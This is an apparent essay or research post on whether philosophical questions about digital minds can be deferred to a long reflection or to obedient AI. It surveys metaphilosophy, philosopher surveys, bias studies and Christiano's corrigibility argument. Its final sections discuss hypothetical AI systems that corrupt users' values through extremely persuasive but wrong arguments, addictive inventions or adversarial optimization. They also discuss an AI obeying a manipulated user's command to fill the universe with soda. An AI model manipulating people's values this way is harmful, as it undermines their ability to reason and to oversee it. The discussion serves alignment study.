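Suppose the question is whether identical copies of a digital mind each count separately, and the right answer is yes. The machine starts with "no", changes to "yes" at step 3, returns to "no" at step 40, and changes to "yes" at step 9,000, after which it never changes again. By the definition, it has solved the problem, even though it gave the right answer at only 37 of its first 8,999 steps.

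An observer who sees only this machine's output can't tell, however long they wait, whether the output will change again. Someone who trusts any answer that lasts for 1,000 steps will stop at step 1,040 with the wrong answer. Someone who waits for 10,000 steps without a change will stop at step 19,000 with the right one, but only by luck, because another machine could behave identically up to that point and change its output again at step 50,000.

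An observer can sometimes tell that an answer is final. No ordinary program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt, but Schmidhuber's machine can do so in a weaker sense. It writes "no", runs the program in question, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program halts, so its output is wrong for only a finite number of steps. An observer who sees "yes" can stop watching, because a program that has halted stays halted, but one who sees "no" has to keep watching. The observer can trust "yes" because they know how the machine works, not because the answer has lasted a long time. But there is no general test for whether an answer is final. Schmidhuber proved that even a General Turing Machine cannot decide, for every program, whether that program's output will settle or keep changing forever.

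Philosophers also keep changing their minds in response to new arguments, and never quite know when they have reached the right answer. As an example, another commenter said that philosophers thought for 2,300 years that knowledge was justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier came up with counterexamples. In a simple case of the same kind, you look at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. Your belief about the time is justified and true, but you don't seem to know the time.

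The comparison does not show that philosophy works, because a General Turing Machine may alternate between two answers forever or settle on a wrong one, and Schmidhuber's definitions do not rule out philosophers doing the same. The comparison does reveal a practical problem for a long reflection. The participants must at some point stop reflecting and act, but even ten thousand years of universal agreement about digital minds would not by itself prove that no further objection was coming.

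Dai says that if such a machine were your only way of solving a set of very important problems, you would try to work out how it functions and make copies. If you couldn't, you would put many layers of protection around it. In philosophy, working out how the machine functions corresponds to solving metaphilosophy. Protecting it leads to familiar forms of deferral, such as a worldwide halt to technological progress, or AI systems that take their goals from simulated humans living in a safe virtual environment.

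### The hidden state

Dai also offers a more concrete model of how people do philosophy. In this model, people propose ideas, arguments and counterarguments, some of which are more likely to occur to them than others, and evaluate these proposals. What they have heard so far changes a hidden state in them, which affects both what they propose next and how they evaluate it.

If Ana hears the argument that a million identical copies count as one mind, she might propose a counterexample in which two people in identical rooms feel exactly the same pain, and judge that relieving only one of them would leave something bad behind. Anyone can write down her counterexample and her verdict. But the discussion may also have made her suspicious of every argument that depends on how to count minds, and more inclined to look for cases that involve pain. She may be unable to describe this change, and it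 will affect how she thinks about other questions for years.

The hidden state makes philosophy hard to copy. Two people could defend the same arguments today and reach opposite conclusions in fifty years because the same debates had changed them differently. A transcript of everything philosophers have said would leave out part of what produced it, which is one of Dai's reasons for doubting that machine learning will capture philosophical reasoning. However, the model is schematic. It fits a person who grows wiser and a person who slowly becomes a fanatic equally well, because it includes no standard for which evaluations are correct or which changes to the hidden state make people better or worse at philosophy.

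### Philosophy as one more science

Timothy Williamson thinks that philosophers exaggerate how different their subject is from others. In *Armchair Philosophy* (2019), he says that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural one. Philosophers can draw on experimental results but mostly don't run experiments. They use both deduction and abduction (choosing the theory that best explains the evidence), and he finds the same mixture in work on the foundations of mathematics. In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy, he added that philosophy isn't a social science either.

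On this account, philosophers would approach digital minds by setting out rival theories of what gives a being moral importance and comparing how well each explains what we already have reason to believe. *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), the abstract of a talk, summarizes Williamson's advice on how to do this well. He recommends that philosophers prefer precision to depth, build formal models with testable predictions where they can, and accept constraints from other disciplines. The speaker grants that this is one fruitful way to do philosophy but criticizes Williamson's version of it.

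*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, considers what Williamson's view of philosophy would mean for AI. It attributes seven claims to him and relies mainly on two. The first is that philosophy has no fundamentally different method from the other sciences, so if we can automate the natural and formal sciences, we should expect to be able to automate philosophy too. The second is that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers and doesn't depend on a few visionaries, so many copies of an AI could work on parts of a problem at the same time.

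The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right, though without much confidence, and quotes Dai's reason for doubt. People seem to understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and they don't seem to make progress in the same way in both, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to work equally well in each.

One reply to the post points out that we have imperfect formal accounts of mathematics, in set theory and logic, and of science, in Solomonoff induction, which predicts observations by starting from the universal prior. We have nothing close to this for philosophy. The reply takes this as evidence that we understand philosophy less well, which would also explain why people make slower progress in it and why AI systems are worse at it. Williamson could answer that kidney specialists learned a great deal about kidneys without a formal theory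 of how to study them, although they could check their work by seeing whether patients recovered.

Another commenter on the same post thought that philosophy differs in kind from physics and mathematics, where people can fix their definitions and move on. Nobody could do much geometry while still arguing about what a point is. Philosophers have to argue about their categories while using them, as when they ask whether two running copies are one mind or two.

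Williamson's view also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that philosophy will be easy to automate. He holds that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. But other sciences differ a lot in how easily a machine can master them, since some have quick, easy ways to check an answer and in others the data take years to collect. So philosophy could be an ordinary science and still be one of the hardest to automate.

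### Philosophy as clarifying language

Many twentieth-century philosophers thought their work was mainly about language or concepts. Williamson disagrees, arguing that someone who studies knowledge is studying knowledge and not the word "knowledge", just as an ornithologist studies birds and not the word "bird". Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein oppose this view and think philosophers should clear up the confusions that language causes, not build general theories.

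If they are right, AI may soon be as good at philosophy as people are. Much of what language models already do is criticize and clarify what people write, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make them better at it. Such an AI would clarify disputes about moral status rather than announce a theory of it. For example, it might point out that two people arguing about whether a copy is "the same mind" agree on all the facts, but one means the same program and the other means the same run of the program.

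How much this helps with deferral depends on how much disagreement remains once the words are clear. Some questions may disappear, but two people could agree on exactly what a copy is and still disagree about whether a million copies of one program should outvote a town. A Wittgensteinian AI could make sure they understood each other, but they would still have to decide how to count the copies' votes.

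### Philosophy as splitting off new sciences

On another view, philosophers are better at posing questions than at answering them. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* raised this against Dai's claim that philosophy is a general problem solver. He argued that philosophers find a big question and slice off a piece small enough for some other science to work on. He thought their thought experiments often pose a question very well, but their proposed solutions are nowhere close to satisfactory. Someone replied that physics, although it has its own department, is still largely the philosophy of matter, in which case philosophy has answered a great many questions. The dispute is only partly about what to call physics. If the first commenter is right, philosophers who reflect on digital minds for a thousand years will produce better questions, but we will need some other science to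 answer them.

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning entry in a competition on automating philosophy and wisdom, Thane Ruthenis says he thinks the core of philosophical reasoning is finding a set of concepts that divides a domain into parts that people can study separately. Chemists can work without training in psychology because earlier thinkers found such a division. A good set of concepts is much simpler than a full description, predicts well, and works across the whole domain. The theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were thought to release, failed the last test. Its defenders had to give phlogiston a positive weight in some materials and a negative weight in metals, which get heavier when they burn.

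Ruthenis borrows a formal version from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Let *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on be the details of some domain, such as the features of many individual trees, and let *H* be a candidate high-level concept, such as "tree". The concept is a good one if, once you know *H*, the other details tell you almost nothing more about any particular *Lᵢ*:

P(*Lᵢ* | *H*, all the other *L*s) ≈ P(*Lᵢ* | *H*).

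Philosophical reasoning, on this account, is finding *H* when you have only the details. Ordinary reasoning uses an *H* you already have, and it can be very sophisticated, as when engineers turn a nuclear reactor's specification into instructions for manufacturers. Ruthenis thinks finding *H* takes far more computation than using it, but believes the main obstacle to automating philosophy is the lack of a precise definition like this one. He expects AI at or above human level to be capable of philosophy.

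This account seems to suit some questions about digital minds better than others. Better concepts might help us work out which programs have experiences, just as chemists' concepts help them predict which substances will burn. But Ruthenis judges concepts by whether they make prediction easier, and two moral theories could be consistent with exactly the same predictions about what digital minds will do and feel, yet differ about what we owe them.

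### How anyone could recognize a solution

The commenter who doubted that anyone could know they had solved metaphilosophy proposed something more practical than Dai's standard, which was to understand philosophy as well as we understand mathematics or science. Researchers could build a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with each other and with human reasoning set aside for the comparison. The models could give different answers, as long as each rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous. If this remained true as the models improved, people could begin to act on what most of them approved.

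Dai thought that this could work but was much riskier than really understanding philosophy. The models may all fail on entire classes of philosophical problems, and nobody would test for those failures because nobody has yet realized that the problems exist. A long run of agreement doesn't guarantee that the models are right, just as a long run of steps without a revision doesn't guarantee that a General Turing Machine's output is final. Agreement is even less informative if the models share a blind spot with the people who built them. Understanding could give more assurance, as it does for the observer who sees "yes" in the halting example and knows why the answer can't change.

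Another alternative Dai preferred was to put some of the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe and productive environment, without time pressure, and let them hand over to other reasoning processes when they chose. The commenter had said that nobody knows how to specify a process of reflection that would certainly reach the right outcome. Dai admitted he couldn't give all the details, but he didn't think working them out would be hugely difficult.

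Another commenter doubted that metaphilosophy could be solved before particular philosophical problems. He argued that if we believe running a computation would solve a hard philosophical problem, we must already know a lot about that problem or similar ones. He found it more plausible that some community would first make great progress on many particular problems in fields such as decision theory and the theory of knowledge. Its members might then notice a few "generators", general techniques that produce many of the solutions, such as translating a problem into a standard form and solving it in that form. If they also had philosophical reasons to expect the generators to work on new problems, they would, in his view, have solved metaphilosophy.

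Dai said that the commenter's view and his were close, but thought it quite possible to understand a class of problems better than any one member. For example, a programmer who gives an AI a good decision theory can rely on the AI to solve a complicated decision problem that the programmer barely understands. This works because the theory already defines what counts as a good decision. We have no equivalent for philosophy, and it is hard to see where one would come from except from problems that people have already solved. However, when the commenter argued that walking is much easier than programming a robot to walk, Dai made the good reply that people can already do philosophy, though very slowly, so they may not need to solve many more problems before they can study how they do it.

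One commenter pointed out that a solution to metaphilosophy need not lead to a solution to philosophy. In his view, philosophers appeal to intuition because observations need interpreting, the axioms of logic need some support, and they have found nothing else to use, not because they think intuition is especially reliable. Even with a perfect understanding of how philosophy works, people could learn only that their answer about digital minds rests on an intuition they cannot check.

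Some people think metaphilosophy poses no problem to solve. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes how he moved from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability, decision theory and finally metaphilosophy, each time by asking what lay behind the previous subject. It seemed to him that every line of inquiry led there. The first commenter took this as a bad sign. He called the concept "hopelessly broad", since thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it, and said that a category containing everything is usually a sign of confusion. He expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking in isolation, because people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

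Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had succeeded that way before. The commenter answered that building things and debating people had made him much less confused about practical decisions and his own values. He didn't name any philosophical problem that someone had solved this way. His warning about isolated abstract thought is still good, but it applies to nearly all work on digital minds, not just to metaphilosophy.

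A broad concept can still be useful, and the same commenter mentioned computation as an example. It covers everything from adding two numbers to simulating the weather. In the 1930s mathematicians proposed several definitions of it that looked unrelated, then proved them equivalent, which is a strong reason to think they had found one thing. Nobody has shown anything like this for the accounts of philosophy. Choosing the theory that best explains the evidence, clearing up confusions of language and dividing the world into new sciences may be different activities that happen to share a name. If so, an AI could be excellent at one and poor at the others.

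## Whether people with enough time would reach good answers

If people can do philosophy, but only very slowly, an obvious remedy is to give them more time. This is the idea behind the long reflection, which Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both proposed. But more time helps only if something moves people toward better answers as they think, and Dai doubts that people can count on this.

### What Ord and MacAskill propose

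In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of destroying itself or its prospects stays low. It then reflects, and only afterward tries to achieve its full potential. MacAskill describes a similar period of reflection in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

In his replies to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says he thinks the reflection should ideally last thousands of years. Galaxies slip out of reach as the universe expands, so waiting means losing some of them, but he has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future.

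Ord would postpone only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligent AI or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. People could go ahead with one of these once they were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. Meanwhile, they would build narrower tools to help them think, such as Wikipedia and computer programs that prove theorems. In Dai's 2019 list of routes, the long reflection begins after AI arrives, but Ord always pictured it before superintelligence and believes that MacAskill did too. Ord prefers this order partly because people could then reflect without first taking the risk of building a superintelligence.

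Ord doesn't want a formal structure for the process, since philosophy has had none for three thousand years. He expects any traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai is less confident. He thinks that people with our present flaws could drift toward wrong answers, or stop early because they all wrongly believed they had finished. He also thinks humanity can become secure only once it has largely corrected itself. If Dai is right, only the long reflection could produce the security that Ord wants in place before it begins.

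Ord claims that if we remove the traps and give the process long enough, "we should get there". This is true only if people are more likely to move toward good answers than away from them.

### When more thinkers help

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows how much depends on this. Suppose that *n* people, where *n* is odd, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

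P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over all *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If *p* is 0.55, a majority of 101 people is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 people about 99.9% of the time. But if *p* is 0.45, these figures fall to about 16% and less than 0.1%. If everyone makes the same mistakes, a thousand voters are no better than one.

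Reflection depends on similar conditions to voting. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thought that much moral progress comes from ideas spreading through a network of people who have different blind spots and can point out each other's errors. He thought it very unlikely that one person sitting in a room would reach the ultimate theory of ethics. His account requires that people make different errors and can recognize a good correction.

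### How far philosophers agree

Professional philosophers are the closest thing we have to a test of the long reflection. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 English-speaking philosophers to take a survey of 100 philosophical questions, and 1,785 took part. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports the results. The percentages below are the shares of philosophers who accepted or leaned toward an answer.

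| Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Which general theory of ethics is right? (Respondents could choose several.) | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Should you push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people? | No 56%, yes 22% |
| Would you survive if someone copied your mind into a computer and destroyed your brain? | No 54%, yes 28% |

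About 39% also accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. So philosophers, who have thought about these questions longer than any other profession, don't agree on which general theory should guide our treatment of digital minds, or on whether such minds will exist.

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers argues that philosophers have not collectively converged on the truth about the big questions of their subject. He reasons that they have not converged on answers to these questions, so they can't have converged on the true ones. His evidence that they have not converged is an earlier survey, from 2009, which covered 30 central questions. On 23 of them, the most popular view had less than 60% support, and only one view, that there is an external world we can know about, had more than 80%. He contrasts this with the 23 problems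 that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900, most of which they have since at least partly solved.

Chalmers also offers a partial explanation of why philosophers keep disagreeing. A strong argument in mathematics or science can force opponents to give in, but opponents in philosophy can nearly always reject one of the premises and still hold a position they find tolerable. New arguments therefore tend to make both sides more sophisticated without bringing them closer to agreement.

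This evidence is biased against philosophy, because Bourget and Chalmers asked about questions that philosophers still debate, not those that have split off into sciences. A few decades of professional research is also short compared with ten thousand years. Of the philosophers surveyed in 2020, 42% said that their subject had made a lot of progress and 47% said a little, though they have a stake in the answer. Still, nobody has found a method that would take the central moral questions out of philosophy, and the record gives little sign that time alone produces agreement on them.

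Agreement wouldn't prove an answer right, but if a long reflection ended with people as divided as they are now, someone would still have to choose between the answers.

### Whether training makes judgments more stable

Philosophers may disagree because they start from different judgments about cases. This would matter less if their training made those judgments reliable. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested whether it does.

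*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) compared 324 professional philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. Participants read pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one pair, you can save five people from a trolley either by pushing a man in front of it or by switching it to a track where it will kill someone else. The order should make no difference to which acts are wrong, but it changed people's judgments, and by about as much among the philosophers as in the other groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because the participants were adjusting their principles to fit judgments that depended on the order of the cases.

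The philosophers might have answered too fast. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They used trolley cases again, along with a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. Some participants read that a program would save 200, and others that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions and descriptions of the case. The delay didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on these issues.

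A later study, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), is slightly more favorable to the experts. Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Some biases affected even the ethicists, but in some cases they did a little better than the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this doesn't support the usual claim that philosophers' expertise protects them from such biases.

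None of these experiments resembles a debate that lasts for centuries. A single expert may not notice the effect of order, but researchers noticed it, and a patient community could randomize the order of cases and compare the answers. It would be harder to correct for order on a larger scale, because a civilization can't go back and reflect for a thousand years in a different order. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* asked whether someone who plans to learn everything before deciding about ethics should start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, since whatever they learn first will frame what they learn later.

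### Whether people want to reflect

In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai worries that AI alignment researchers think most people try to find the right answers to moral questions, as philosophers do, when only a small minority do. He prefers an account from Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, on which people use displays of morality to gain status, and he thinks this fits both history and the people around him. People seeking status have a reason to adopt whatever moral view their group rewards and to punish anyone who questions it. In 2026 Dai added that this competition for status actively devalues careful philosophy in most places. If he is right, more time to think would also give people more time to compete for status.

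One critic complained that people on these forums rarely define "status" and can use it to explain almost anything after the fact. Another thought that philosophers' low status might be useful, because a society that most honored abstract reflection might get little else done. The desire for status can also help people find the truth. Dai considers his own community lucky because its members gain status by pointing out where others haven't been careful enough, and scientists compete for status by making discoveries. The problem is therefore how to make good reasoning prestigious, rather than how to stop people from wanting prestige. To do that, a community must first be able to tell good reasoning from bad.

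Dai doubts that humanity as a whole would reach good answers. He says that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that the vast majority lack either the ability to reflect well on their values or a philosophical tradition to help them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives figures that fit this view. About 20% of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should rest on evidence. In the World Values Survey, over 90% of respondents in Pakistan and over 50% in Iran agreed that whenever science and religion conflict, religion is always right. Someone who agrees with that statement and someone who rejects it could argue about digital minds indefinitely without accepting the same evidence.

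Dai has also discussed a survey that the same essay reports, on whether anyone deserves to suffer forever. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the 1,084 who met their standards for careful and honest answers. They counted a respondent as "consistent and concerning" only if that person did three things:

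- agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever;
- chose "forever", the last of eleven options, when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain;
- said that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever.

Between 11% and 14% of respondents met all three conditions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

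Dai suspected a mix-up or random answers when he saw a figure showing that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of all people deserve eternal pain. One of the researchers explained that the figure included people who had failed the checks. Among those who passed, a quarter put the share at 10% or more. Dai replied that if the checks made so much difference in China, the Chinese participants had probably been less careful, so even their filtered answers might be noisier.

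Random clicking can't explain the main result. Someone answering at random would agree with the hell statement about 3/7 of the time, choose "forever" 1/11 of the time and nearly always give a share of at least 1%, and so would meet all three conditions only about 4% of the time. Another of the researchers said that the result held even when they dropped the attention checks. But people who habitually choose the ends of scales could still inflate the result, the samples weren't representative, and answers about imaginary hells may not predict what anyone would do. The survey is better evidence that such attitudes exist in every country studied than that their frequency differs between countries.

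Fanatics complicate the question of who should take part in the long reflection. The fairest rule is to include everyone equally, and diverse participants are more likely to catch each other's errors. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that this case for inclusion fails for fanatics, who are certain they are right, want to lock in their values and may regard compromise as betrayal. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* went further and denied that all human values would end up in the same place upon reflection. If the organizers exclude fanatics or limit their influence, they have to decide who counts as one, which means making a moral judgment before the reflection begins.

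### Errors that everyone may share

Fanatics have opponents who can point out their errors, but some errors may be common to all of us because natural selection shaped the minds we reflect with. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine how this worry bears on which values to give AI. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it.

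Debunking arguments treat natural selection as the pill. They have two premises:

1. Natural selection significantly shaped our values.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.

Some philosophers argue from evolution that our values are unjustified. Parents who loved their children, for example, left more descendants, whether or not there was any moral truth about what parents owe their children.

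Philosophers have used local versions of the argument against particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that it undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Isaac Wiegman applies it to our wish for retribution, which would undercut the attitudes in the survey about hell. François Jaquet applies it to the preference for our own species. Dale and Saad point out that an argument like Jaquet's might remove our reasons for ranking humans above AI systems without establishing how the two compare. People would then have less basis for judging what digital minds deserve.

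These local arguments partly support the optimists, because they are examples of people finding and correcting a bias in their own values. The global version is much more threatening. On this version, natural selection distorted all our values so badly that we could know of no way to get from them to the right ones. People couldn't avoid the problem by resolving to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because their choice of that aim would itself rest on a value judgment. Having more people reflect wouldn't help either, because their errors are not independent.

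Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible kind. If an argument would overturn a very large part of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up those beliefs. Some critics also object that the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs. Another reply is that evolution gave us a general ability to reason, which we can use on moral questions just as we use it on black holes, though our ancestors needed to understand neither. But physicists can check their reasoning against observations, while people in a long reflection would have to check theirs against more moral judgments, some of which may have the same distortions. An argument that our attitudes miss an independent moral truth also doesn't threaten moral anti-realists, who think there is no such truth.

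### What past progress shows

Ord is optimistic because people have made moral progress before, often in terrible circumstances and with only a few scattered thinkers free to work on such questions. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and hardly any philosopher would defend this now. Philosophers were sometimes well ahead of everyone else. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote, but never dared to publish, an essay against punishing sex between men, for which English courts could then hang people.

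Philosophers have also given up theories they cared about. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that he had found a contradiction in the system with which Frege hoped to derive arithmetic from logic, and Frege admitted the problem almost at once. The logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by experience. Critics noticed that this principle seemed to fail its own test, and few philosophers accept it today. So philosophers can recognize at least some errors without an experiment. But these errors were unusually easy to find because each theory conflicted with itself. A mistaken view of digital minds could be consistent, in which case checking it for contradictions would not reveal the mistake.

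It is also unclear how much of humanity's moral progress came from good arguments. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a reply to the philosopher Michael Huemer, includes a dialogue about the spread of liberal values. One speaker observes that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, but nobody concludes that ties are objectively correct. Countries copied ties from each other, just as Britain's parliament and bill of rights influenced India's. The other speaker reasonably asks why representative government, human rights and less torture were what caught on. They may have spread because societies with these values were richer or stronger, rather than because the values were right.

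A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued similarly that machines made slavery less useful and gave people time to think about ethics, while television made it more rewarding to look kind in public. He considered most of the improvement superficial, because people say they oppose cruelty to animals but still pay for it. These changes can't fully explain moral progress, since people campaigned against slavery while it was still profitable. But if changing circumstances caused much of the progress, we can't assume that it would continue just because people had more time to talk.

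MacAskill relies on more than time. In *What We Owe the Future*, he treated the long reflection as an ideal and proposed aiming for a "morally exploratory world", in which better norms and institutions are more likely to win out. His more recent idea is viatopia, a state from which humanity can guide itself toward a near-best future. It generalizes the long reflection and allows superintelligent AI to arrive first. To reach viatopia, he would cultivate people's ability and motivation to reflect, and structure collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time.

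This addresses the right problem, since it is meant to make people more likely to move toward good answers than away from them. Dai objects that whoever designs the structure must know which arguments are better, and people disagree about this. He thinks it would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepted it. That seems too strong, because rules that give both sides time to answer, protect dissenters and keep bribes out of the debate probably favor better arguments, and people with very different philosophies can support them. Courts and scientific journals work on similar principles without a theory of good reasoning. But such rules mainly remove obviously bad influences, and they wouldn't correct a bias that everyone in the debate shares. One subject of Forethought's interview with Dai was whether a good future requires people to agree on philosophy or only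 to have good institutions.

### Stagnation and enforcement

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the long reflection entirely. In *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he argues that holding back change everywhere for so long would take something like a world government, which would itself be a danger. He would rather people kept reflecting while civilization continued to grow and compete.

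Ord calls this a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ended. This answers much of the charge of stagnation, since people could go on curing diseases, writing novels and trying out new forms of government, and only a few radical steps would have to wait. But it doesn't answer the point about enforcement, because someone would still have to hold every country and company back from those steps. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which is sympathetic to the aim, calls a literal long reflection probably unrealistic. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thought this kind of coordination was the real bottleneck, and that it was more a political problem than a philosophical one.

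The enforcers would also need to answer some philosophical questions from the start. Ord would allow a radical technology once people were sure its risk was low. If the technology copies human minds into computers, engineers can test whether the copies behave like the originals, but they can't test whether the originals have survived. More than half of the philosophers in the 2020 survey thought the originals would not survive.

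## Why an obedient AI does not remove the problem

People who reason badly on their own might do better with a good assistant. Many AI alignment researchers would therefore defer moral questions by building AI that does what its users want. Such an AI would let its users decide, for example, whether you survive when engineers copy your mind into a computer. It would keep them safe while they thought about the question and help them think.

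### The case for an obedient assistant

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this kind of assistant in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, clarify his preferences and stay in control. Such an AI would act on its overseer's short-term preferences. It would turn off when she pressed the off button because she would prefer that, so nobody would have to design a special incentive.

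Christiano thinks this gives engineers much more room for error in aligning an AI. Suppose an AI has a slightly wrong picture of what its overseer wants. If it simply acted on that picture, it would pass the error on to any AI it helped to build. But even a rough understanding of the overseer is enough to tell that she wants the picture to improve, so a corrigible AI would help her correct it. Each generation of AI should then come closer to what she wants. Christiano concludes that engineers only need to build an AI that is close enough for this correction to begin, even if it doesn't exactly share humanity's values or philosophical views.

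However, this process corrects only the AI's picture of the overseer and leaves the overseer's own mistakes in place. Dai had found Christiano's argument persuasive, but in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) he pointed out that if people can be wrong about their own values, an overseer and her corrigible AI together form an agent whose preferences may be distorted. She might give too much weight to an ideology of her time, or have no interest in arguments against her moral beliefs. Perhaps people also tend to correct themselves, so that slightly wrong human values improve over time. But then researchers who taught an AI human values directly could also tolerate small errors, and obedience would lose one of its main advantages.

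In a 2025 forum discussion, a philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety gave Dai another reason for optimism. The philosopher expected aligned AI to be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it would try to act on. If you asked it about digital minds, it could set out every possible position, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of this. Others can't fully trust even that part, because people make mistakes and checking a philosophical argument takes almost as long as producing one.

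Dai answered that the map grows exponentially. For example, if every argument has five objections and every objection has five replies, the tenth round contains 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, arguments. Reading that round at one argument a minute, without sleeping, would take almost 19 years. An assistant would therefore have to leave out most of the map, and choosing what to leave out takes philosophical judgment. Dai also noted that philosophers who have read the same literature often draw different conclusions from it. He expected that many people would be very tempted to let AI draw the conclusions, especially if new technology kept raising urgent philosophical problems.

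*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI?* (2023), a response to Dai, argues that it might be fine to build an intent-aligned superintelligence before solving metaethics. The post imagines that the head of an AI company gives such an AI a single command, "maximize ethical goodness". If asked right afterward, the user would say that ethical goodness might include things they hadn't thought of, that it doesn't include favors for friends, and that its meaning wouldn't change if power later corrupted them. An AI that followed the intention behind the command would therefore look for what the user had missed and ignore any later corruption. The post's author had once thought it very important to solve metaethics first, but came to agree that an AI at least as good at metaethics as its user could take over the thinking.

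The post argues that GPT-4 already understands that people want a world without cancer or poverty, and that a superintelligence would hardly be worse than GPT-4 at understanding our conception of ethics. This is a good answer to the fear that an obedient AI would follow a badly worded command to disaster. It is less convincing about open questions, such as how to count a million copies of one program, because our conception of ethics may not settle them. A user who commands an AI to do whatever is good has asked it to find the answer without telling it how, so the AI needs philosophical competence of its own.

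The post does accept a narrower worry, that users may have bad values by the time they give the command. In an example it calls silly, Coca-Cola runs an AI advertising campaign so persuasive that anyone in charge of a superintelligence would order it to fill the universe with Coca-Cola. The AI would comply, because the user would really mean it.

### How AI could change what people want

The victims of the Coca-Cola campaign suffer value corruption, a change in their values by a process they would reject if they understood it. In 2018 Dai described two more realistic ways AI could cause it. An AI that sincerely tries to help its user could corrupt her values by accident, and other people could use their AIs to corrupt her values on purpose.

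Dai's worry about accidents rests on an analogy with machine learning. An image classifier can be reliable on pictures like those in its training data and fail badly on others. Researchers can also find adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool the classifier but look normal to a person. Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of such weaknesses, since they too were formed in a limited range of situations. AI could give people power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or invent things far more addictive than video games. If a user asked for help with a moral question, the AI might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

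Even the search for what a user most wants could turn up adversarial examples. Suppose she rates each option *x* as follows:

rating(*x*) = worth(*x*) + error(*x*),

where worth is what the option is really worth to her. If worth and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, then on average half of what makes the top-rated option stand out is error. The expected error in the best-looking of ten options is about 1.1 standard deviations, and in the best-looking of a million it is about 3.4. In this model a wide search is still worthwhile, because worth rises by the same amount. But if huge errors are more common than huge differences in worth, a wide enough search will mostly find errors. A commenter on *Corrigibility* suggested that the AI should judge each option by a pessimistic estimate of its value, and be more pessimistic the more options it searches. That would help, but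 the AI would still need some idea of how large people's errors can be.

An alignment researcher replied to Dai that people are less fragile than classifiers, because they can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people argue themselves into what they already want to believe. Cults exploit such weaknesses even though their persuaders are only human.

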